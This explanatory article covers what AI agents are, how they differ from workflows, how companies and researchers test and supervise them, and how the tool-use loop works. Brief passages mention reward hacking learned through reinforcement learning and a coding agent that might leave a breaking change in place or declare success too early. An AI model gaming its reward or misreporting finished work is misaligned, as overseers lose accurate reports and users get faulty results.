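# Research on autonomous AI agents: how they differ from commercial products, how they are tested and supervised, and what makes them risky

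## What an AI agent is and how it differs from an automated workflow

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing actions, carrying them out with tools, and checking the results before choosing again. A programmer might tell one to find out why an application crashes. The agent opens files, runs the application, edits a line, runs it again, and stops when it judges that the fault is gone. A chatbot that only answers questions with text does not take these steps.

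Offices have relied for decades on software that works unattended, such as payroll programs that pay thousands of people every month by following steps a programmer wrote. An AI agent can also work unattended, but nobody has written out the steps it will take.

### The parts of an agent

A *language model* is a program that developers train on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. That training also lets it answer questions, write code and, inside an agent, name the next action to take. On its own it produces only text. To affect anything else it needs a *tool*, something outside the model that it can request, such as a web search, a database query or a program that sends email. The model writes the request in an agreed format, known as a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out.

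The ordinary software around the model is the *scaffold*. It gives the model its tools, runs the tool calls and returns the results. It usually stops when the model gives a final answer, but sometimes it stops because the run has reached a limit on the number of rounds. A scaffold can be quite short. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes most agents as little more than a language model using tools in a loop.

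The *environment* is everything the agent can observe and change, such as files, websites, accounts and other agents. It matters as much as the model does, because an agent that can reach only three test files can do far less damage than the same agent with access to a company's bank account. A *run* is one attempt at a task, including every action and result from the first instruction until the agent stops.

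*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes a run as a loop. In each round, the scaffold gives the model a record of the request and everything that has happened since. The model either writes a final answer or calls one or more tools, in which case the scaffold adds their output to the record and starts the next round. *GraphFlow* (2026), a paper on making automated work more reliable, expresses the same loop mathematically. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ of its environment and has a memory mₜ of earlier steps. It takes the action aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ), where the policy π is the rule that turns observations and memories into actions. The action changes the environment, and the agent updates its memory to mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ) before the next step.

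In the agents people build today, π is a language model, but the notation doesn't require one. It also describes a thermostat, where o is the room temperature, π is the rule "below 19 degrees, switch on the heating", and the memory is empty.

### How the word came to cover thermostats

This oddity is much older than language models. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) dates the first indexed use of the word in AI to 1973, when Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger described an "actor" as an active agent that plays its part on cue from a script. By the 1990s the word had spread across the field, and several people tried to define it.

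Russell and Norvig give the widest definition of an agent in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a textbook first published in 1995 and adopted by hundreds of universities. They define an agent as anything that can be viewed as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. As they acknowledge, this includes even a pocket calculator, which responds to "2 + 2 =" by displaying 4, though viewing it as an agent doesn't help anyone understand it. Russell and Norvig offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to classify everything as either an agent or not.

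In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) use a stricter definition. Under what they call the weak notion of agency, an agent operates without direct intervention by people, communicates with other agents, responds in good time to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuit of goals. A stronger notion, common among AI researchers of the time, added that designers think of the system in terms of knowledge, belief, intention or obligation. They had a reason for requiring more than autonomy and rationality. In an earlier survey, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages* (1994), they had noted that even a transistor has both if one defines the words loosely enough. Describing a system in terms of beliefs doesn't show that it is an agent either. Borrowing an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, they point out that one can, without contradiction, describe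 a light switch as an obliging agent that passes current whenever it believes someone wants it to, but that this is useless because people already understand switches well enough without it.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected about ten definitions of an agent and tested several against a payroll program. Pattie Maes of MIT, whose work on artificial life includes *Artificial life meets entertainment* (1995), required a complex, changing environment and a set of goals for which the agent was designed. Franklin and Graesser were not sure that this excluded the payroll program. In their own definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, follows its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not meet this definition because its output does not normally change its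 next input, and because it runs once and then stays idle until it is called again. Franklin and Graesser acknowledged that a thermostat does meet it, and accepted this as one of the risks of proposing a definition.

They also conceded that a class containing thermostats, bacteria and schoolteachers was probably too large to be useful, and suggested narrowing it by requiring properties such as planning, learning or communication. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) instead keep simple programs, such as one that flags incoming email, in the class, but their teaching slides call these agents trivial because the decisions they make are trivial.

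People who test agents or write rules about them need a more precise definition. Bent argues that researchers cannot compare or reproduce results when "agent" may mean a robot that plays hide-and-seek in one paper and a chain of language models giving medical advice in another. She sets three minimum conditions. The system must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment; it must pursue goals by planning and carrying out several steps; and it must keep track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. These conditions exclude a thermostat, which doesn't plan, and a basic chatbot, which only returns text. Bent treats autonomy, the one property that nearly all the early writers insisted on, as a matter of degree.

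### Where the next step comes from

Language models made a simpler test possible. LangChain, a company whose software developers use to build agents, defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow, meaning the order in which its steps happen. Anthropic makes the same distinction between workflows, in which code written beforehand fixes the order of steps, and agents, in which the model chooses the next step as the work proceeds. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the model determines how many steps there will be, as well as which ones and in what order.

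The test does not depend on beliefs or intentions, and it rules out the thermostat. It also separates using a language model from being an agent, which advertising tends to conflate. A company might have one model write a product description, a second translate it into French and a third check the translation. If code always calls them in that order, the system is a workflow, however capable the models are. A system whose model picks its own steps is still an agent even if the model is weak and picks them badly, because the test does not measure ability.

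### One disputed invoice, handled two ways

Suppose a furniture supplier bills a hotel £40,000 for 500 chairs at £80 each. The hotel replies that the bill is too high and mentions "the ones we sent back". The supplier has to work out what the hotel owes.

In a workflow, a language model might read the email, pick out the invoice number and label the complaint "price", "quantity" or "something else". For a quantity complaint, code fetches the delivery note and compares it with the invoice. If the delivery note shows fewer chairs, code calculates the credit. If the figures match, a language model drafts a polite refusal. Complaints labelled "something else" go to a clerk. Here the label is "quantity", the delivery note shows 500 chairs, as the invoice does, and the hotel gets a refusal within seconds. The refusal is wrong because the hotel returned 60 damaged chairs, and the return is recorded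 in a warehouse database that nobody thought to include in the workflow.

An agent starts from a goal (find out what the hotel owes and propose a settlement) and a set of tools for searching orders, deliveries, returns and correspondence. It reads the invoice and the delivery note and finds that they agree. Since the email mentions chairs sent back, it searches the returns and finds the 60 chairs. It then finds no sign that the supplier has already credited them, works out that they come to £4,800 at £80 each, drafts a credit note that brings the bill down to £35,200, and stops. Nobody told it to look in the returns database for this complaint, and on the next dispute it might consult two records or twenty.

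The same freedom can produce a different error. Suppose the agent finds a salesman's email offering the hotel 10% off, and stops reading before the manager's reply withdrawing the offer. It then credits the hotel £4,000 it was never due. The two mistakes also need different repairs. A programmer can add a returns check to the workflow, and every later quantity complaint will go through it. The agent's mistake can't be fixed by adding a missing line of code. Its developers can reword its instructions or require a clerk's approval for any credit it issues, and then they have to test it all over again.

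### What each gains and loses

A workflow's great advantage is that people can list its branches and test them one by one. They can't do this with an agent because it may take different paths through the same task on different runs, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out. What an agent finds early on also affects what it does later, so a mistake in the second step can spoil the tenth. Anthropic warns developers about these compounding errors and advises them to test agents extensively in closed-off environments first.

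A workflow is also usually cheaper to run. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, compared a fixed script with an agent on a real job, which was to log in to a laboratory's web portal, find each of a doctor's patients, and download their recent mammogram and breast ultrasound reports. Both processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

| | Fixed script | Agent |
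|---|---|---|
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |
| Correct decisions about which documents to collect | 98.9% | 96.5% |

The agent's results also varied more from week to week. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model from 2025, so a stronger model might well close the gap in accuracy, though probably not the gap in cost. A more serious limit is that the portal stayed stable, so the experiment didn't test how the agent copes with redesigned web pages. Such changes typically break scripts of this kind, and handling them is the main thing agents are supposed to be good at.

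Running costs exclude the cost of building a system, which can be larger. *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (2024) includes an interview with the head of revenue operations at a big company that tried to automate invoices without language models. The company signed a $150,000 contract for software that follows a fixed script, then took more than a year to put it into use, partly because its staff found it hard to say exactly what the steps were. The script let five people do the work of twenty, but the company did not extend the method to other work, and only about half of the processes it wanted to automate looked feasible. These difficulties are an argument for agents, which can take on work whose steps nobody can write down in advance. But the company also assigned two full-time employees to watch the script, because one wrongly processed invoice could cost it tens of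 thousands of dollars. When errors are that expensive, there is a case for using a fixed script because it is more predictable than an agent.

Developers' guides mostly advise caution about using agents. Anthropic recommends the simplest design that works, which may be a single call to a model, and reserves agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), published eighteen months later, also advises starting with workflows, but its advice is not fully independent because it takes its catalogue of workflow patterns from Anthropic.

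### Mixed systems and an unsettled word

Many systems combine a fixed workflow with an agent. The supplier could keep its fixed sequence for price and quantity complaints, send only the "something else" cases to an agent, and leave the issuing of credit to code. *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) describes such a system for modelling debris flows. Its programs always have to run in the same order, and an agent in full control would have to work out that order again on every run and could get it wrong each time. The researchers therefore fixed the sequence in code and used agents only where judgement was needed. Older automation platforms, where office staff build workflows by connecting blocks on a screen, now combine the two as well. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many include blocks that call an agent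 for tasks such as drafting a reply to a customer or passing a message to the right person. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026) goes further and also places agents at the forks in a business process, where they choose the branch.

*GraphFlow* reverses this arrangement. The agent selects or writes a workflow and launches it. Ordinary software then executes the steps without using the agent to choose the next one, unless the workflow includes a step for a model.

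With so many combinations, the difference between workflows and agents looks like a matter of degree. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) divides it into four levels. At the lowest, a model computes a result and the workflow continues as planned. At the second, the model's output selects one of a few branches that programmers laid out, as the label on the hotel's complaint did. At the third, the model repeatedly changes the course of a series of computations. At the highest, the results feed back into the model and change it. Anthropic's list of workflows includes a pattern in which a central model breaks a task into pieces that nobody defined beforehand and hands them to other models. By the run-time test, this pattern is at least partly an agent.

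Not everyone uses that test. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still find no widely accepted definition. They note that OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". This definition concerns how little the user has to do and doesn't specify whether code or a model picks the steps, so the supplier's invoice workflow might qualify. Product descriptions are often vaguer. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) cites material that calls an agent something that "uses artificial intelligence", which could cover almost any chatbot. The programmer Simon Willison, in a note on Anthropic's guide, complained that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. Wooldridge and Jennings had warned in 1995 that "agent" could become a "noise term".

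Users share this confusion. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which users were unsure what an agent could do and some misjudged when they needed to take over. Some hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it.

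## How research on agents differs from building agent products

A company that sells the furniture supplier an invoice agent needs it to settle disputes correctly day after day. When the agent makes mistakes, the developers usually restrict it. They might confine it to complaints about returned goods, or have a clerk approve every credit above £500. A researcher could instead give the same agent more freedom, by removing the clerk and connecting more databases, and plant a contradictory email among the records to find out when it starts crediting money that nobody owes. That failure, which the developers would need to fix, may be the researcher's main finding.

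Failures also harm different people. If the product credits the wrong sum, the supplier or the hotel loses money and the developers may lose a customer. A researcher working on copies of the records risks little more than time and computing bills. A mistaken research finding harms the people who later build on it, which is one reason conferences press researchers to publish their code and data. Companies have less reason to publish theirs, and doing so could help their competitors.

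Buyers judge a product by whether it saves more than it costs. *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* uses this measure. Anthropic, which sells AI models, surveyed more than 500 technical leaders for the report and found that eight in ten organisations believed agents had already brought them a measurable return. A researcher would also want to know how often those agents were right and whether another team would get the same result.

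### What companies put into use

Companies seldom explain how their agents work, so the best evidence comes from asking developers in confidence. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agent systems and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main analysis covers only the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or in a pilot with real users. Of the 20 systems discussed in interviews, 14 were in production and six in pilots. Their jobs included processing insurance claims, finding the cause of website failures and exploring chemical data.

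Companies limit how much most of these agents do on their own. Of the 60 deployed systems whose developers answered the question, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also set the sequence of tasks in advance. One system for insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent has freedom only within each task. By the run-time test, this system is part agent and part workflow, so the study partly describes workflows. Only one team lets its agent explore without such constraints. That agent updates old code to run on newer versions of a data-processing program, and it works in an isolated copy of the system where automatic checks catch faulty code.

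Fourteen of the 20 teams use a model as the provider supplies it and steer it with prompts (written instructions). Five train the model further on their own examples, at least for some clients. One uses models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and developers adjust it towards the behaviour that earned reward. Reinforcement learning is popular among researchers and raises scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The teams told Pan and colleagues that further training takes a lot of work and would have to be repeated whenever the provider replaced the model.

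People do most of the checking of deployed agents. Among developers of 31 deployed systems who said how they evaluate them, 74% named human review and 52% named a second language model acting as judge. Many use both. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark. Building one can take months of collecting and labelling cases, and in some work the right answer is known only later. The insurance team, for example, may learn of an error only when someone loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

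These percentages are less reliable than they appear when other papers repeat them. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), for instance, quotes them next to the figure of 306 practitioners, although each of the three main percentages is based on at most 60 answers. Pan and colleagues found participants largely through their own professional networks and at events about agents, and they warn against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The figures also cover only systems that had reached users. Without a comparison with failed projects, nobody can tell whether tight limits on autonomy made these systems succeed, since the failed projects may have had similar limits.

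The survey provides some evidence that researchers allow more autonomy than companies do. When Pan and colleagues include prototypes and research systems along with deployed ones, a larger share of the systems run for tens of steps or have no set limit. But this adds only 29 systems, and the researchers did not follow any of them from prototype to product.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a larger survey with 1,340 responses from November and December 2025, had similar results on training and human review. It found that 57% of organisations do no further training, and that about 60% of those that evaluate their agents use human review. The surveys differ more on testing. About 52% of LangChain's respondents run agents on test sets before release, compared with five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed. LangChain sells tools for testing agents, and 63% of its respondents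 work in technology, so its survey may have reached people who test more than most. The two surveys may also count different things as a test set.

By 2026, some product teams were working in a way that looks more like research. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers of software-engineering agents between February and May 2026 and surveyed 80 more. Many now write their tests early and use the results to guide the design, much as an experimenter would. The developers also said that a weakness of this method is that a team can come to treat its tests as the definition of correct behaviour only because it has no others.

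### Where research and product work overlap

The same people often research agents and build agent products. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, five of whom train the models inside coding agents, and found that the distinction between model research and production engineering is fading. Laboratories also publish research about their own products. They can measure things that outsiders cannot, such as how customers use Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, but they choose which measurements to release.

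University researchers sometimes restrict agents just as companies do. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) describes two agents that develop mathematical models of how materials respond to being deformed. The Creator proposes a model and the Inspector checks it. The researchers fixed this alternation in code instead of letting the Creator decide whether it needed inspection, because even Claude Opus 4.7, a leading language model at the time, proposed physically impossible material models about one time in ten when nothing checked its work. They wanted usable material models and valued autonomy only if it helped produce them.

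The difference depends more on what someone wants from the agent than on who employs them. A scientist who uses an agent as a research tool needs it to be dependable, as a company does, while one who studies the agent itself has reason to push it until it fails. Both kinds of scientist usually rent the model from a company, which causes more trouble for research than for most products.

### Experiments on models that change or disappear

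Most leading models are *closed*, meaning the provider runs them on its own computers and users send requests over the internet. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights (the numbers that training produced), so anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy and run it.

In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) measured how far research on language depends on closed models. They used a language model to extract the models named in 74,029 papers published between 2018 and 2026, and checked them against the providers' retirement dates. Of the papers published since 2023, 47.8% used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of all the papers that used these companies' closed models relied on at least one version that its provider had retired or marked for retirement. About a third used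 at least one that had been shut down, and in 1,348 papers every such model had been shut down.

The audit covers language research in general, so the share for agent research could differ. Once a model is retired, nobody can check a doubted finding by running the experiment again, though the finding may still be true. Medicine has the same problem. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical abstracts, using GPT-4o, a closed model, to extract the names. In 42% of the mentions, the model had already retired when the paper came out or was due to retire within two years. Only 3% had retired before publication, so others had some time to repeat most of the studies, but not much.

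A model can also change while keeping its name. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions, as Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). But after its return it handed some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026). A researcher who tested "Fable 5" as a coding agent in early June and again in July might have tested two different models.

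Product developers also face this problem, which Lyu and colleagues call the "change nothing, change everything" effect. When a provider updates its model, an agent starts to plan and use tools differently even though its developers haven't changed their own code or prompts. Some companies that Pan and colleagues studied keep old models running beside new ones for this reason. A company can test the new model and repair its agent, but a researcher can't repair a published result about the old model this way.

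How much this matters depends on the research claim. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by how open a model must be to support them.

| Claim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A model has done this at least once | Yes | Yes |
| This model succeeds at a certain rate | Only if the exact version is known and stays available | Yes |
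| This model is better than that one | Only if, in addition, researchers can separate the model from the software around it | Yes |
| This mechanism inside the model causes the behaviour | No | Sometimes |

The first row includes proofs that an agent finds and a checker confirms. Such a proof remains valid even if the provider later deletes the model. Most research on agents, though, involves claims like those in the second and third rows. Claims in the third row are especially hard to support because a closed product may contain hidden instructions, filters or search tools. When one product outperforms another, an outsider can't tell whether the model or the surrounding software is the reason.

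### What happened when researchers tried to repeat the work

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat published experiments. They began with 85 studies from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those came with code and data that looked complete. Only five of the 18 were complete enough to run. None of the five fully reproduced its published results, though two seemed to do so in part.

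Dong and colleagues cite this as a failure to reproduce any of 85 studies, which makes it sound worse than it was, because Angermeir and colleagues could run only five. Thirteen of the 18 attempts ended because the studies' materials were incomplete, before any change in a model could affect the results. Poor record-keeping is common elsewhere too. In the 74,029 papers, only 14% of references to closed models gave the exact version. Using open-weight models would solve the problem of model retirement, but not poor record-keeping.

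Dong and colleagues found that 53.6% of papers since 2023 use at least one open-weight model. The median size of these models is 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small enough to run on a single good graphics card. Papers that use models above 70 billion parameters come from a narrower group of institutions, probably because larger models need more expensive equipment. A university group may therefore have to choose between a stronger agent and a weaker one that others can test again in five years.

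Cost makes repetition harder still. Lassiter and Bent, drawing on a 2025 proposal for a shared agent leaderboard, report that the existing software for testing agents is slow and complicated, and that evaluations often ignore large differences in what agents cost to run. Simple statistics show why the bills grow. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and a researcher wants to estimate p to within ten percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. The number of runs needed is about

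n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / 0.1)²

which comes to 96 when p is one half. At $2 a run, 50 such tasks would cost $9,600, and the researcher would have to pay again for every model or scaffold in the comparison. Running each task once and averaging the results is far cheaper, but it can't show whether the agent would succeed twice in a row on the same task, which is what a customer cares about.

Dong and colleagues want authors to report the exact version of each model, how they accessed it, its retirement date and what they spent. They also ask for a plan for after the model is retired, such as saved outputs or a named open-weight substitute. For an agent, saved outputs would mean the full record of each run. Others could use that record to check whether the researchers scored the runs correctly and to look for errors they had missed. But they couldn't learn from it what the agent would have done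 if a web page had loaded slowly or a file had been missing.

### Whether product practice says anything about more autonomous agents

Pan and colleagues treat the constraints of production as a research subject. Companies avoid further training because switching to a new model undoes it, so researchers could look for training methods whose results carry over between models. They could also work on monitoring and error recovery, since companies lack quick ways to tell whether an agent was right. Pan and colleagues think that frequent human involvement may remain a deliberate design choice even when models improve.

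*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats reliability as something to measure separately from ability. It proposes that an organisation set minimum standards of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it leaves a trial, as aviation authorities do before an aircraft enters service. The standards would be higher for agents with more autonomy. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites studies of how developers test agents, how to trace a failure to its cause and how much energy agents use.

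There is, however, a good case against generalising from products. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that agents carrying out predefined workflows may need little oversight, while agents that act independently may need much stricter checks and monitoring. Applying one standard to both would either restrict the first group unnecessarily or leave the second dangerously under-supervised. Companies have mostly told researchers about systems close to the first group. An agent that stops for a person after ten steps has no chance to go wrong at step 200, so even a perfect record in use is no evidence of what it would do there.

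The disagreement is largely about why companies impose the limits. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* attributes them to the unreliability of current models. If that is the whole explanation, the limits should loosen as models improve, and the 2025 figures describe a temporary stage. The interviews suggest that unreliability is only part of the explanation. A better model would make fewer mistakes with insurance claims, but the insurer would still take just as long to discover each one.

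Agents have gained the most autonomy in coding, where developers can run a program within minutes of an agent writing it, which suggests that quick checking matters a great deal. Anthropic reported that Claude Code wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's own codebase as of May 2026, a figure that Lyu and colleagues cite. Anthropic sells the agent, and the figure doesn't show how long the agent worked before someone looked at the result. Still, it fits the view that companies give agents more freedom where they can check the work easily. If so, their products are a good guide to which work people can check, but to learn how an agent behaves over hundreds of unchecked steps, researchers have to let it take them, preferably somewhere it can do no harm.

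## How an agent uses tools, step by step

An agent repeats the same loop of request, action and result, however many steps it takes. The model does not execute anything itself, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, so the scaffold can check each request and refuse it.

### One round of the loop

At the start of a run, the scaffold gives the model the task, some general instructions and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. The model relies mostly on this information to choose a tool, so a vague description can lead it to the wrong one.

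To use a tool, the model writes a short piece of structured text. A request to run one file of software tests might look like this:

```
{
  "id": "call_1",
  "name": "run_tests",
  "input": { "file": "test_credit.py" }
}
```

The input holds the *arguments*, the values the tool will work with. The id matches each result to its call, which matters when the model makes several calls at once. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format in which the scaffold can also flag a result as an error.

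The whole loop fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
record = instructions + tool list + task
repeat, up to the limit on rounds:
    reply = model(record)
    add reply to record
    if reply has no tool calls:
        return reply                  # finished
    for each call in reply:
        if check(call) finds no fault:
            result = run(call)
        else:
            result = error message
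        add result to record
return "limit reached"
```

Products used for serious work run on the same loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes it as the loop that powers Claude Code, and Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) introduces the version in OpenAI's coding agent.

The check in the middle catches only some mistakes. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, distinguishes two kinds of error. The model is less likely to recover from requesting a tool that doesn't exist or sending a malformed request. If the tool instead rejects a value, such as a departure date in the past, the error message explains the problem, and the scaffold should pass it on so the model can try again. The check can also miss a wrong value in the right format. For example, a schema can require a refund request to include an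 account number, but the request will still pass if the model copies the number from the wrong email.

### A failing test, fixed in six rounds

Suppose the furniture supplier has a program that calculates credit for returned goods. In one test, a hotel returns 60 chairs at £80 each in two loads, 50 and then 10. The credit should be £4,800, but the program gives £4,000. A developer asks a coding agent to find out why and fix it.

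| Round | What the model requests | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the failing test | Failed: expected 4800, got 4000 |
| 2 | Open credit.py | Code that takes 20% sales tax off the credit for some customers |
| 3 | Delete the tax line and run the test again | Failed: expected 4800, got 4000 |
| 4 | Put the tax line back and open returns.py | A loop that stops after the first record of returned goods |
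| 5 | Make the loop read every record and run the test again | Passed |
| 6 | Run all the program's tests | All 38 passed |

In the seventh round the model calls no tool and writes a summary for the developer, so the scaffold stops.

The model went wrong when it misread a result. £4,800 is exactly £4,000 plus 20%, so when the model read the tax line, it treated tax as the cause. But the tax rule doesn't apply to this hotel. The program had counted only the first load, and 50 chairs at £80 also come to £4,000. The code in credit.py didn't rule out the tax explanation, but the test in round 3 did.

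In round 4, the agent could easily have moved on to returns.py without restoring the tax line. The hotel's test would still have passed in round 5, but the program would have started giving other customers too much credit. Running all the tests would have exposed the error only if one of them covered the tax rule. An agent can also stop too soon, by declaring success after round 5.

### How the method arose

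In 2022, researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. A model that reasoned in writing but had no tools could invent a fact and build on it, while one that only acted tended to lose track of what it was doing. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the two by letting the model write thoughts between its actions. It enlarges the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is everything the model could write in ordinary language. A thought from L, such as "The missing £800 looks like sales tax", changes nothing outside the model and brings back no result, but it joins the record that the model reads before choosing its next action.

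For their main experiments, Yao and colleagues gave PaLM, a large Google model, new tasks without training it. They showed it only one to six worked examples in which a person had written out thoughts and actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about finding and using household objects, the model succeeded in 71% of games with the best set of examples, against 45% when the examples contained actions but no thoughts. Even the worst set with thoughts reached 48%. On a simulated shopping site, adding thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%, still well below the 59.6% that expert human shoppers achieved.

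ReAct, which combines thoughts with tools, scored lower than reasoning without tools on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages (27.4% versus 29.4%). Yao and colleagues read 50 of ReAct's wrong answers. In 47% the reasoning went wrong, sometimes because the model kept repeating the same steps, and in 23% a search returned nothing useful. None of the errors came from invented facts, which caused 56% of the errors in reasoning without tools.

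*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes these gains to worked examples that closely resembled the task, rather than to mixing thoughts with actions. Even replacing words with synonyms could disrupt the results. This is a serious objection to ReAct as evidence that models can plan. It matters less for the loop, which developers kept as they moved from showing models examples to training them.

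An early way to train a model to use tools came from Meta. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, wanted a model to learn when a tool would help without people labelling thousands of cases. They had a fairly small model, GPT-J, insert possible tool calls into ordinary text. In a sentence about 400 of 1,400 participants passing a test, for instance, it might call a calculator just before the words "29%". The researchers ran each call and kept it only if the result made the following words easier to predict. If L is the model's prediction error, or loss, on those words, the rule was to keep a call when

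L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the loss when the model sees the call and its result, L⁻ is the lower of the losses with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. They then trained the model on the text with the surviving calls in it.

The trained model scored 40.4% on ASDiv, a set of school mathematics problems, while GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%. The same trained model scored 14.8% when the researchers blocked its tool calls, which is a better comparison because it isolates the effect of the calculator. But Toolformer was not yet an agent. Schick and colleagues allowed at most one call per problem, and the model's training data had no examples of one tool's output being used as another's input, so it could not have got past round 1 of the chair problem.

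In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) redesigned the interface a model uses, without changing the model. They tested it on 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects, each with tests to show whether a fix worked. An agent built on GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of them, compared with 3.8% for the best earlier system, which wrote its fix in one go without running anything. On a subset of 300 tasks, the same model solved 11.0% with a standard Linux command line and 18.0% with commands designed for the model.

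Small details also mattered. A file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time gave the 18.0% result, while one that showed 30 lines gave 14.3% and one that showed the entire file gave 12.7%. A search tool that displayed matches one by one, as many editors do for people, was worse than no special search tool, because the model tended to go through every match until it ran out of money or space. When a command succeeded silently, the scaffold reported that it had run and produced no output, because silence confused models.

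The interface also rejected edits that would have introduced syntax errors, and the score fell to 15.0% without this check. With the check in place, an agent trying to make an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed attempt. Part of that drop may be because harder edits are more likely to fail the first time.

The runs Yang and colleagues recorded look much like the chair example. The agent usually began by reproducing the fault or searching for the code that caused it, then alternated between editing and running code.

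### How current agents learn and act

Toolformer's training judged one call at a time. Developers now also train models on whole runs, using reinforcement learning. They choose tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as a software fault with tests, and let the model attempt each one many times. A run that passes might earn a reward R of 1, and one that fails 0. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to increase the average reward over the runs it produces:

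J(θ) = E[R(run)]

Nobody has to label the individual steps. If checking a second file often comes before a passing test, training makes that kind of step more likely, so a model can learn to chain tool calls and recover from mistakes. It can also learn a trick that earns the reward without completing the task.

Many agents act by writing code. To add up 200 invoices, a model could make 200 calls, or it could write a ten-line program that fetches them all and have the scaffold run it in one round. The program is much faster, but it is harder to predict what it will do. For example, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) warns that a rule allowing any database query that starts with SELECT, the command for reading data, isn't enough, because the query can call functions that do more than read.

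Other agents operate a computer through its screen. The scaffold sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with a position to click or text to type, and the scaffold sends back a new screenshot. In 2024 Yang and colleagues considered models unable to handle graphical programs this way. By 2025 several systems did so, including UI-TARS, which learned from screenshots, and Agent S2, which combined a general planner with specialised parts. *CUA-SWE* (2026) tests agents on tasks that involve both writing software and operating a computer, and uses automatic tests to check the software they produce.

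Working through a screen lets an agent use programs that nobody adapted for it, but gives the scaffold less information about what each action does. The scaffold can easily hold a call named "issue_credit" for approval, but a click 640 pixels from the left could open a menu or confirm a payment. If the page shifts after the screenshot, the click may also land on the wrong button. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that software makers should redesign software so that machines can call it directly, instead of adapting agents to screens and commands meant for people.

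### Common standards for connecting agents

Without a shared standard, developers have to write a separate connector for every pairing of an agent with a service. Ten agents and 50 services would need 500 connectors. With a shared standard, each agent and each service needs only one implementation of it, or 60 in total.

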